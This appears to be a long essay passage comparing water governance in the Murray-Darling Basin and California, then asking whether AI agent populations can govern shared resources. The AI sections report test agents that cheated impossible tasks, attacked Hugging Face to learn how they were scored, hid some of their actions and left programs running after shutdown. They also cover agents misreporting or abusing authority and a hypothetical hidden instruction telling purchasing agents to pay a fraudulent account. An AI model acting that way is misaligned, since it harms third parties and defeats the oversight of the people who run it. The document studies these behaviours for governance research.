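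The National Farmers' Federation puts total water recovery at around 98% and opposes buying any more. That figure requires counting the original 2,750 gigalitres as fully recovered, including the 605-gigalitre offset. The total is about 2,742 of 3,130 gigalitres, or 88%, if we count only the part of the offset that the states had delivered.

The federal government had spent or contracted A$6.95 billion of the A$9.12 billion committed to this program by May 2023. Much of the argument is about how to spend the rest. The government can buy water rights from willing farmers, or pay for more efficient irrigation and keep the water saved. By mid-2023 it had put A$384 million into efficiency projects for the additional water and recovered 26 gigalitres, at about A$15 million per gigalitre. SBS News' *Federal Government buy back Gigalitres of Murray Darling Basin water* describes a later purchase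 of a similar volume for an estimated A$205 million, or about A$8 million per gigalitre. The water rights may not be equally reliable, and some of the efficiency money went to unfinished projects. But the parliamentary brief also cites evidence that buying water is the quickest and cheapest way to recover it.

But purchases can hurt small towns that depend on irrigation, and the governments of New South Wales and Victoria strongly oppose them. In 2015 the federal parliament capped purchases at 1,500 gigalitres. By 2023 the authority was advising that the governments could not meet the plan's June 2024 deadline. The federal government then made a new agreement with every basin government except Victoria's, and that December parliament repealed the cap on purchases and extended the deadlines. The states now have until the end of 2026 to finish the offset projects, and the federal government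 has until the end of 2027 to recover the additional 450 gigalitres. If the offset projects fall short, as many probably will according to the parliamentary brief, the government will have to recover more water from users.

Two reviews are now under way. Country News' *Report reflects basin voices* reports that the authority must complete its first ten-yearly review of the Basin Plan in 2026, after which the federal government will decide what to change. A separate review of the Water Act released its interim report on November 5, and its final report is due in February 2027. Writing for an environmental law group, Bulling (2026), in *Water Act review*, welcomes the review's support for clarifying the Act's environmental priority but complains that it does not examine whether the existing limits leave the rivers enough water. New England Times' *Water watchdog pushes for Basin overhaul* (2026)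 reports that the water watchdog sees the same review as a chance to fix deep failures in how the basin is run, which drought has exposed. By November, the watchdog's own oversight role was also under review.

### California creates its own local agencies

Langridge and Ansell explain that for over a century, California law let landowners pump groundwater from under their land with almost no regulation. The state had no permit system, and disputes went to court. In drought years groundwater supplies more than half the water Californians use, so the aquifers fall fastest when rivers and reservoirs are low.

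During California's 2012–2016 drought, farmers drilled deeper wells, and more than 2,000 households reported that their wells had gone dry. In September 2014 the state passed the Sustainable Groundwater Management Act. It required local governments in the more heavily used basins to form groundwater sustainability agencies by mid-2017, and cities, counties and water districts formed more than 260. The worst-affected basins had to adopt plans by January 2020 and have until 2040 to stop the damage from overpumping. The act exempts the adjudicated Los Angeles basins from most of these requirements.

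A basin can benefit greatly from having an organization that matches its boundaries. In a 2016 talk, summarized in Maven's Notebook's *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management*, Blomquist compared court judgments in the older basins to constitutions, because they settle who has a vote and what the members may decide. He also noted that the 2014 act recognizes that people other than pumpers have a stake in a basin. But the act did not guarantee one organization per basin. The Delta-Mendota basin ended up with 23 agencies, whose plans were inconsistent in important respects.

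In 2023 the state water department found the plans for six badly overdrawn basins, including Delta-Mendota, inadequate and referred them to the State Water Resources Control Board, which can put such basins on probation. According to the State Water Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Updates* (2026), most pumpers in a basin on probation must report how much they take and pay the state $300 a year per well plus $20 per acre-foot. A farm that pumps 1,000 acre-feet a year from four wells would owe $21,200. The local agencies keep all their powers, but if they still fail to produce an adequate plan, the board may develop an interim one.

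### Two basins on probation

On April 16, 2024, the board made Tulare Lake the first basin in the state to go on probation, citing sinking land, falling groundwater levels and poor water quality. Sinking is especially serious because clay layers can compact when water is pumped out, and compacted clay never regains all of its storage.

California's water board put the Tule basin on probation next, on September 17. The basin's managers had submitted a much better plan the month before, but the land was still sinking, according to Courthouse News' *California water board puts Tule Subbasin on probation* (2024).

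A farm bureau in Kings County sued over the Tulare Lake decision in May 2024, arguing that the board had exceeded its authority. That September, a trial court suspended the board's actions throughout the basin. An appeals court reversed the suspension in 2025, but on August 12, 2026, the trial court issued a narrower order that protects pumpers in the territories of two local agencies. The judge heard two days of argument in October and gave no date for a decision (Lopez 2026, *Kings County Farm Bureau lawsuit awaits court ruling*). More than two years later, the board therefore still can't enforce probation in part of the first basin it acted against.

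In Tule, eight local agencies asked for "good actor" exceptions to the fees and reporting. After farmers made their case for almost five hours in April 2026, the board unanimously refused, according to SJV Water's *State board denies requests by Tulare County farmers to be exempted* (2026). An exception would have rewarded agencies for doing better than their neighbors, but all of them draw on the same groundwater. The board did excuse about 3,000 pumpers in the two basins who each take no more than 20 acre-feet a year.

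Delta-Mendota had a better result. Its 23 agencies aligned their plans in 2024, after the state stepped in. In April 2026, the board returned the basin to the water department's ordinary oversight (State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin exits state intervention, returns to DWR oversight*). That spring, Tulare Lake and Tule were the only basins on probation.

### What moved up and what stayed

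| | Murray-Darling | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits** | The federal plan limits diversions in each valley | State law sets the goal and the deadline, and local agencies set pumping limits |
| **Review** | The federal government must approve the states' water plans | The state water department assesses local plans |
| **Power to step in** | The federal government can have a missing plan written | The state board can impose probation and write an interim plan |
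| **What stayed at the lower level** | States issue water rights, divide up each year's water and build the offset projects | Local agencies can meter wells, limit pumping and charge pumpers |

Neither place became fully centralized, but Australia centralized more than California because its federal plan now sets the limits on water use. The federal government also pays for most of the offset projects, and a state that depends on federal money may be less independent than it appears in the table.

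"Recentralization" only partly describes California's 2014 act. The act took power mainly from individual landowners and gave most of it to new local agencies, so the number of independent rule-makers rose even as the state became stronger.

### Did divided authority fail?

The Murray-Darling is the better test because it was already polycentric before the drought. Over decades, its governments stopped overuse from growing but did not reverse it. A plausible reason is that cuts needed unanimous consent, so an upstream state could block those that would mostly benefit its downstream neighbors. On this reading, the states failed at the task that most needed coordination, and recovering water on a large scale required a federal law and federal money.

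California offers much less support for this reading. Most of its basins had no constraints on pumping, so they had no working polycentric system to fail. The drought exposed the weakness of hoping that pumpers would organize by themselves. This is evidence against expecting self-governance to emerge wherever people need it, but not against governance by several coordinated authorities.

Supporters of polycentric governance can say that both systems did what theory recommends. Carlisle and Gruby's model includes centers at different levels, and in Mansbridge's account the state's threat to impose a solution helps users agree on one. Delta-Mendota fits Mansbridge's account well, because its agencies resolved their differences under the threat of probation and the state then withdrew. The lower levels also kept enough independence to resist. Victoria stayed out of the 2023 agreement, a farm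 bureau stopped a state agency in court, and South Australia has appointed a Commissioner for the River Murray to press for the whole plan, including the last of the additional 450 gigalitres.

This second reading can explain almost anything, because power staying local can be taken as evidence that the local bodies are coping, and power moving up as evidence that the system is adapting. To be testable, it has to rule out some outcomes. It would be wrong if the lower bodies lost the ability to refuse or appeal, if the higher government kept emergency powers after the lower bodies had met its conditions, or if that government had to rescue them in every drought.

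By those standards, California looks more like adaptation so far, although Tulare Lake and Tule could still change that assessment. Australia is harder to classify because its federal limits were meant to be permanent, unlike Germany's pandemic law, which expired within a few months. Permanent limits may be quite reasonable for a permanent problem, but adopting them meant accepting that agreement among the states was not enough and that a basin-wide limit needed an authority no single state could veto.

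Speed is a poor argument for the intervention in either place, whatever the merits of central authority in an emergency. The Basin Plan came five years after the Water Act, and its last deadline falls 20 years after the Act's passage. California took almost ten years to put its first basin on probation and has given the worst basins a total of 26 years to comply. The droughts supplied the political support for long-term rules.

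### Whether the water came back

A higher government can change the rules without improving the resource, and a change in rainfall can easily make the new rules look effective. Suppose an aquifer falls 5 feet in every dry year and rises 3 feet in every wet one. In the ten years before a new law, seven are dry, and the water level drops 26 feet. In the ten years after it, only four are dry, and the level drops 2 feet. The smaller drop comes entirely from having fewer dry years, but someone comparing only the two totals might think the law had nearly solved the problem. If dry years now lowered the level by 3 feet instead of 5, there would be much better reason to give the law some credit.

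California's recent figures have this problem. State reports show that underground storage rose by about 8.7 million acre-feet in the very wet water year of 2023 and by another 2.2 million in 2024. Farmers pump less in wet years and agencies have more water to put back into the ground, so the gain is weak evidence of how the basins will do in the next drought. In the last one, the state received reports of more than 1,400 dry wells in 2022 alone, although the worst basins had adopted their plans two years earlier. Those plans had barely begun by 2022, so the dry wells aren't a fair test of the law, but the plans clearly didn't protect the households that relied on those wells in time. The state has also projected that 698 wells in Tulare Lake are at risk of running dry in a drought.

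In East Turlock, groundwater pumping fell by more than the local agency's target for 2025, according to Save US Farms' *East Turlock Farmers Are Cutting Groundwater Use Under SGMA* (2026). But farmers there still face a 40% cut over 16 years, and they have yet to make most of the hard decisions.

The Murray-Darling has had longer to respond. About 28% of the water that farms, towns and industry once took now goes to the environment, counting water recovered before the plan. Country News' *Basin plan faces funding and climate challenges* reports that the authority's own 2025 evaluation found significant environmental benefits. Ecological decline has stopped at many sites. But native fish are in poor condition in 19 of the basin's 23 catchments, and the rivers have not made a lasting recovery across the basin. This is partly because weirs block fish and land along the banks is damaged, so more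 water alone may not fix it. Three wet years from 2020 make it harder to tell how much the plan contributed to the improvements.

Researchers could run better tests in both places. California ranks its basins by a point score and requires plans only above a threshold, so they could compare basins just above the threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be fairly similar. In Australia, they could compare wetlands that received recovered water with similar ones that did not, during the same dry years. Neither test would show what the lower authorities would have done if nobody had intervened. For the Murray-Darling, the best guide to that is the period from 1995 to 2007, when the states had a cap and a common council and faced a worsening drought, but left most of the overuse uncorrected.

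## Whether AI agent populations meet the conditions for self-governance

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for its owner, such as booking an appointment or running an experiment. When agents with different owners share a computing budget, calendar or server, each can gain by using more, just as each of the ten farmers could. The people who governed canals, fisheries and aquifers well usually knew one another, expected to meet again and could not easily do without the resource, but AI agents may have none of these reasons to cooperate.

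Most of the evidence comes from simulations, where ruining a fishery does no real damage. Some comes from an incident in which agents under test attacked a real company, and very little comes from agents that the public uses.

### People in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied groups of people who invested in a shared resource. The more a group invested, the lower its average return. In some groups the members could talk, in some they could penalize one another, and in some they could do both, but nobody outside the group enforced anything.

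According to Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026), people in these experiments who could not communicate earned 37% of the possible maximum, while those who could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties earned 97–100%. Talking seems to have a larger effect than punishment. From another experiment, Reason magazine calculated that groups would harvest about 530 tokens with neither talk nor punishment, 882 with talk alone, and 902 with both. Still, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, many people in Ostrom's experiments were willing to pay to punish free riders.

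AI agents may respond differently from people. Ruan and Zhang report that Dante repeated the experiment in 2025 with five AI agents. The agents earned the maximum when they had both agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk. If other models behave the same way, agents need enforcement more than people do.

### Simulated fisheries

In GovSim (2024), a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, AI agents share a resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve the resource, and Ruan and Zhang report that the best survival rate was below 54%. The models tested are now far out of date, but newer ones have had trouble too.

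*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies five agents that write their own rules in a similar fishery. The agents fish for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the lake doubles each round, up to a limit, and an agent that can't cover its need of seven units a round drops out for good. The agents discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them, and software enforces those that pass. When the limit is 100 units, the agents need 35 units a round and can take 50 indefinitely. In the harshest version, the limit falls to 56, so they can sustainably take only 28 of the 35 units they need.

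The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| | Agents could not make rules | Agents could make rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough fish | 5% | 5% |
| Too few fish | 0% | 2.5% |

Each figure covers 40 runs, five with each of eight models, several of which are small. The gain in the first row, from 21 runs to 30, is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Self-made rules may therefore have helped when conservation was easy, but they made almost no difference in the two versions that tested resilience.

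### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied situations closer to those agents will meet at work. In 77 simulated scenarios, it compared a coordinator, one agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had their own agent. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for software fixes before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate agents could exchange messages.

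| | Measure | Separate agents (Opus / Sonnet) | Coordinator (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | Share of the best possible value | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| **Software fixes** | Share of the best possible value | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
| **Clinic** | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% / 65% | 84% / 74% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

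This result is weaker evidence for central control than it looks, because the coordinator received every user's request directly, an advantage few ministries have. The separate agents were also not a polycentric system, because none of them could make rules for the others. They were more like the ten farmers before they held a meeting.

Shared direction closed much of the gap between the teams and the coordinator. In the computing setting, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead always did better than teams without one, and when the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator. In the clinic, giving every agent three extra instructions raised the teams' success to 95% for Opus and 92% for Sonnet, both above the coordinator. But the researchers chose the lead and wrote the instructions, so these results show only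 that agents can work well under good rules and leave open whether agents will produce such rules themselves.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

One group of agents did organize itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes a hacking test that OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents in July 2026. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

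The agents divided up work, named owners for shared tools, and adopted rules that let an agent call a hold or a veto. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, then went ahead.

The agents organized in this way to pass the test, at the expense of a company that had no say. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, yet more than 90% of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. A population of agents can therefore harm the public even when it has working rules, volunteers and a division of labor.

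These agents also all worked for one company in an internal test. They had a common aim, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents with competing owners would cooperate as readily.

### Membership and identity

In the cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, communities with clear membership succeeded far more often than those without it. Clear membership is harder to maintain among AI agents than among Maine fishers, because an agent's owner can start ten copies in a moment. Suppose ten owners have one agent each and a server divides its time equally among agents. If one owner adds ten copies, they have 11 of the 20 agents, and their share of server time rises from 10% to 55%. The water users' association near Los Angeles avoided this problem by basing votes on how much water each member pumped, so a company gained no votes by splitting in two.

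Agents also have trouble knowing who wrote a message. On the message board, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures, which let others check whether two messages were signed with the same secret key. METR counted 429 signed messages and found one agent that apparently acted on a signature without checking it.

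Cryptographic signatures could give agents more reliable identities than many people have online. But they can't show whether one owner holds 50 keys, so stable membership has to be based on owners.

### Repeated dealings and a stake in the resource

Suppose the ten farmers have agreed to give up their extra day of pumping, and the agreement ends for good if anyone breaks it. A farmer who breaks it gains $42 that day but loses $30 on every later day, because everyone goes back to overpumping. If the farmers always have a probability *d* of interacting for another day, the expected future loss is 30*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds $42 only if *d* is above about 0.58.

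The farmers can expect to be neighbors for years. For an agent that shuts down when it finishes a task, *d* is close to zero by the end of the task. Its owner may continue dealing with the other owners long afterward, but this restrains the agent only if the other owners can trace a breach to its owner and the agent has instructions to take those future dealings into account.

Yet the message-board agents helped one another without any such future. Some that were about to shut down set up programs to send the others information about the scoring afterwards. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain why they followed other agents' requests, but METR did not investigate this. Whatever the cause, owners can't assume the next model will have the same inclination.

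An agent's dependence on the resource is equally uncertain. Farmers at the tail of a Nepalese canal lose their crop if the water doesn't come, regardless of what they are told. Rehm's agents had to catch fish to stay in the game, but adding a single sentence to their instructions could raise the share voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The agent's owner has the lasting stake in the resource, and the agent acts on that stake only as far as its training and instructions convey it.

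### Monitoring when everyone can see everything

Agents can exchange messages almost instantly, and computers can record everything they do, whereas the West Basin pumpers had to report their own water use. Monitoring should therefore be the condition that agents meet most easily, but the experiments show that agents can have information without using it.

In the group orders and bookings studied by Paliskara and colleagues, users' agents sent the relevant request to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of cases, but the request was in that agent's working memory when it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that prevented the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus teams honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the same cases were rerun without the check.

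Agents in larger groups can also leave the work to each other. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in teams with a common goal, so it doesn't test a commons. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to balance catching more cases against the cost. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, than for the same model working alone. The gap was only about 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had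 the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model's ability did not predict how well its teams would behave.

The sepsis teams were less likely than lone agents to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across the five models, a lone agent outscored the basic team by about 24 points on average. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the gap to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviors explained much less of the gap in the news task. Group chat and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give every agent a written safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program.

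Someone must also read the complete records, and agents may tamper with them. In about 7% of the agent records that METR examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, although every case it found was a small test. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days. It relied heavily on AI to read the records, using one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It found errors in the AI's analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception.

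### Sanctions that hurt

A lobster fisher in Maine who loses a trap has to pay for a new one, but deleting an AI agent may cost its owner almost nothing if the owner can start another copy. A fine or a lasting loss of access to the resource would be more likely to hurt the owner, but only if it applies to the owner rather than to one replaceable agent.

Agents are also reluctant to impose some penalties. In Rehm's fishery, they often proposed laws that would remove a member but seldom passed them. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal came later and the ballot named nobody. These votes were mostly about coping with a shortage, so agents might be more willing to remove an agent that had broken a rule.

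Agents can also harm one another for other reasons. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the agents may have been setting better priorities, but the affected users had not agreed to those priorities. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that agents with more authority than others exploited it, and that some misreported information. Someone would therefore have to monitor any agent with the power to punish.

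### Authority to make rules

Self-governing communities did better where the government recognized their right to make rules, and the Nova Scotia lobster harbor that lacked this right was fragile. AI agents have only the authority given to them by their owners or by the companies running the systems they use. An owner can overrule an agent or change its goals at any time, so the agent is no more independent than a users' committee that an agency can overrule at will.

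Rehm's agents had more authority than most, since software carried out their laws automatically. Yet in the version with too few fish, only 2.5% of groups survived without starvation when the agents voted on rules in the ordinary way. Rehm tested three changes to this version separately. Survival rose to 27.5% both when agents could reason at greater length and when they began with a reserve of 100 units. It rose to 15% when one agent could make rules without a vote, though chance could more easily explain that gain. Every group that succeeded through longer reasoning removed someone, whereas ten of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five members. As in the river basins, resources mattered at least as much as who made the rules.

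Agents outside the laboratory seem to have made little use of any authority they have. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a system for running personal agents, and Moltbook, a social network for them, and found technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. More than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, but only about 12% were active during the period studied, and attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded 6.7% of the time. Ruan's foundation proposes its own governance system, so he has an interest in finding that governance is missing. The figures also don't show how the same agents would have behaved under shared rules.

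### Local knowledge and diverse judgment

Fishers know their own harbor, and people in different harbors try different things. Agents can have local knowledge too, because each may know things about its user that the others don't. In the clinic, however, teams did worse than coordinators when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients that Opus teams failed in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end, so the main problem was often that agents did not act on what they knew.

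Diverse judgment is harder to get when many agents run on one model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one research model. Such copies may all miss the same problem, just as backup bodies that rely on one estimate can all fail in the same drought.

Groups can learn from parallel experiments only if somebody tries something different. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but an out-of-date report still listed it as unavailable. In a test with two models, agents given only the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules never tried the recovered server in 1,152 decisions. A 69-word explanation that the server might recover led 58% of one model's agents and 99% of the other's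 to try it, but only when the report also had a more detailed layout.

The second problem appeared once the agents knew the server was working. Nine jobs remained, and the recovered server could handle six while the other could handle two. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that had the explanation and saw proof of the recovery, every agent chose the recovered server, so each group completed six jobs and left the other server idle. If each agent had chosen the recovered server independently with a probability of 7/9, a group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

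The agents then received numbers with no instructions for using them. When each agent in a group had a different number, two of the models spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs than when everyone had the same number. Different numbers are a simple way to keep identical agents from crowding together, but they don't give any agent knowledge that the others lack.

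## What resource governance can and cannot justify for AI agents

AI agents may be poor at governing themselves, but people could still govern them through arrangements borrowed from fisheries and aquifers, and several recent works propose something similar. The evidence from shared resources supports these proposals more for some kinds of misbehavior than for others, because overusing a shared computer resembles overfishing much more than spreading a fraud does.

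### What the proposals would govern

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's eight design principles to the inputs of AI (data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy). Communities would manage these inputs through bodies such as data cooperatives and public computing programs, each nested in larger ones. The evidence consists of published examples and the author's own ratings of how developed such institutions are, which the paper calls "a map, not a measurement". Penalties are rated the weakest area, since most of these bodies can punish free riders only by expelling them. The proposal concerns who controls AI's inputs, so it has little bearing on what a running agent may do.

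*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, deals with agents' conduct. It distinguishes agents that all belong to one organization, agents from several organizations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. Under shared rules, the organizers would set quotas, keep joint records and pause activity when a resource runs low. On the open internet, volunteers would build identity registries and reputation systems. The study's evidence combines simulations, security demonstrations, real incidents and comparisons with human institutions, including research on the commons.

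Reid and colleagues use "polycentric" only for the open internet, where they say most of the necessary infrastructure is immature or missing. Their middle category often fits the 1961 definition better, because independent organizations there deal with one another under common rules. But if one marketplace writes all the rules, the arrangement is closer to centralized governance.

Other proposals rest mainly on theory. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes that companies use Ostrom's principles, such as penalties that rise with repeated offenses, to keep agents working toward the company's goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes machine-readable rules that specify how to detect violations and what penalties follow, with both applied while the agents run. Ruan derives sixteen institutions for agent societies from the sociology of Talcott Parsons and finds at most 19% of their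 64 component functions in the OpenClaw system. That is evidence that OpenClaw lacks functions the theory calls for, but not that adding them would prevent harm.

### Letting many bodies govern agents

The evidence from resource governance supports this idea. Decentralized water regimes succeeded much more often when their authorities coordinated, and people close to a resource often know things that central officials don't. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) also argues that central oversight and periodic audits become less effective once models negotiate and coordinate without constant supervision. It proposes distributing authority within the network of models itself.

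Having several centers doesn't make any of them accountable to its members. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested this with 30 agents that could stay independent or join a group led by one of them. Each group's *m* members, including the leader, split a fixed cost *K* equally. The leader could also take money from a member, who would then leave at the next opportunity.

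When a member leaves a group of *m*, the leader's share of the cost *K* rises from *K*/*m* to *K*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *K*/(*m*(*m* − 1)). If *K* is 1, the increase is about 0.17 in a group of three and 0.01 in a group of ten, so the threat of leaving weakens as the group grows. With the values the researchers chose, groups of three to seven were large enough to be worth joining and small enough for the threat to deter exploitation. At those sizes, 30 agents would need between five and ten leaders.

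The agents, all running on the small model GPT-6 Luna, formed several groups. At least two groups of the right size existed in 117 of 200 periods. But the groups kept growing, losing exploited members, and forming again.

| | All agents began under one leader | All agents began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Exploitation of members after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
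| Leaders' share of the gains from joining | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that the members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed alone. Starting with dispersed authority helped them a little, but competition among leaders left them with less than a tenth of the gains. One reason is that leaders could replace the members they lost, and the researchers made this easier by letting agents rejoin their former groups. The groups also had no common court, so the study tests competition more than the whole polycentric arrangement.

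The results also depended on which model was the leader. In identical situations, the larger model GPT-6 Sol chose to start exploiting members 42% of the time, compared with 32% for Luna. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore distinguish how widely a system disperses authority from how differently its centers behave, since centers that all use one model may differ very little.

### Keeping safety limits under one authority

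If one careless owner can harm everybody, a limit that no owner may relax is very valuable. This conclusion draws on the hundred towns around one lake and on Brazil's satellite enforcement against forest clearing.

But the argument depends on an authority that sees the danger, chooses to act and can reach everyone. Canada had full power over the northern cod and largely ignored its own scientists, and Brazil's government weakened its own enforcement. On the open internet, it isn't clear that anyone has that reach. Reid and colleagues find no party with the standing to issue identities to all agents or to shut them down across platforms. A company that hosts a model has more control than any fisheries ministry, because it can block a dangerous request for every customer at once, but it can't do this for models people run on their own machines.

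### A central floor with local rules

Maine's lobster fishery combined statewide size limits with harbor territories, and both California and the Murray-Darling Basin now combine limits or deadlines from above with local discretion. Similar designs for agents already exist. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), global rules bind every agent, and rules for a particular workflow or agent can add to them but not override them. Ruan and Zhang propose that people write basic rules that agents cannot change, that agents write the rules for particular tasks, and that the agents' owners bear the penalties.

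*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes limits on groups of agents as well as on each agent. With only individual limits, a thousand agents that may each spend $500 can spend $500,000 between them. A joint ceiling of $50,000 would stop them after the first hundred had spent their limit. Under the proposal, an agent that copies itself also could not give the copy more permissions than it has.

Knowing where to set the floor is much harder. Water authorities had decades of measurements and could tighten a limit that proved too loose, yet they still argue about whether the Murray-Darling limits are right. Regulators can't set limits on disasters by trial and error, because they would learn that a limit was too loose only after a disaster happened. Many resource regimes, including some that failed, also combined a central floor with local rules, so the successes alone are weak evidence for that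 design.

### A thousand purchasing agents

Whether a lesson from resource governance carries over to AI agents depends partly on whether the harm builds up gradually and visibly, whether people can reverse it, whether it stays local, and whether failures happen independently.

Suppose a hundred companies own a thousand purchasing agents, which all look up prices through one service that can answer 10,000 requests a minute, or ten per agent. If 100 agents double their requests, the total rises to 11,000 and the service has to refuse about 9% of them. If 500 agents double theirs, it has to refuse a third. The operator can watch the refusals rise and has time to respond, as pumpers can watch a water table fall.

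Now suppose an outsider sends five of the same agents a hidden instruction to pay $500 into a fraudulent account and forward the message to five other agents, chosen at random. If every agent that receives the message obeys within a minute, about 30 have paid after two minutes, 140 after three and nearly all of them after six. Each payment looks like an ordinary purchase, so a manager who checks once an hour may find nearly $500,000 gone. The threat is plausible, because a security assessment cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook.

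The damage to the price service is easy to reverse. The operator can limit each agent to ten requests a minute, and the service soon works normally again, although some orders will have been late. The payments are much harder to reverse. Once money or goods have passed to another organization, the sender needs that organization's cooperation, a contract or a court to get them back. Companies could hold every payment to a new account for an hour, which would slow down honest purchases but give people time to cancel fraudulent ones.

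Congestion also stays fairly local, since it delays only the companies that use the service. It could spread if the refused agents all switched to a second service and overloaded it too. The harmful message is designed to spread. One company with poor security exposes the other 99, however strict their own rules are, so the companies are in the same position as the towns around the lake.

Shared flaws matter in both cases. If the thousand agents run on the same model, they may all ask for prices at nine o'clock, but the operator can give them different times. A shared flaw has a far larger effect with the harmful message. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of obeying it. If those chances are independent, an average of 0.5 agents obey the first five messages, 0.25 obey the next round, and so on, for an average total of one agent. If the agents share one model, there is a 10% chance that every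 agent obeys.

| | Chance that nearly all 1,000 agents obey | Average number that obey |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently | Practically zero | 1 |
| Agents all share the same flaw | 10% | About 100 |

Unlike in the separate fisheries, independence here also reduces the average damage, because agents that ignore the message stop it from spreading. The one advantage of a shared model is that a single correction can protect every agent. But the correction has to arrive within minutes, and a hundred companies that all use the same fraud detection program may not notice the problem any sooner than one company would.

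### Sharing a service and preventing a disaster

The price service resembles a common-pool resource on most of these points, so the evidence on shared resources is a reasonable source of ideas for managing it. The operator could publish each company's use, let the companies help set the quotas, and raise the penalty for repeated overuse. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint would fail, for much the same reason as among the ten farmers, so someone has to enforce the quotas. The evidence is less clear on whether one body or several should do so.

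The record helps far less with the fraudulent payments, and less still with rare harms that could be much worse. Fisheries and canals fail often enough for researchers to count the failures, but a village's century of peacefully sharing pasture doesn't show how to prevent an event that may happen once. A regime with a 1% chance of a disaster each year has about a 5% chance of getting through 298 years without one. Researchers would therefore need roughly 300 disaster-free years, from one regime or many similar ones combined, to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 1%.

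For failures that spread quickly, Reid and colleagues look to financial markets, where circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall too fast. In the purchasing example, a halt after three minutes would limit the loss to about $70,000. But they point out that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across many platforms, and that it is unclear who would be legally protected if they intervened. A false alarm would also stop a thousand honest agents, so someone has to decide how much evidence justifies a halt.

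### What would supply direct evidence

Ruan and Zhang have registered an experiment in which 200 agents share a pool of resources and work on a common project. At round 100 the researchers add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 with high reputations and mark one finished piece of work as a failure. They specified what would count against their ideas. For example, they predict that ungoverned agents will complete fewer than 40% of the project's milestones, and would take a figure above 60% as a sign that governance isn't needed. They have not yet reported results.

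The experiment has a dated shock and predictions made in advance, which most resource studies lack. But because three shocks happen at once, it will be hard to tell which one a regime withstood. The researchers also designed the experiment mainly to detect large differences between governance and no governance, rather than differences between several authorities and one.

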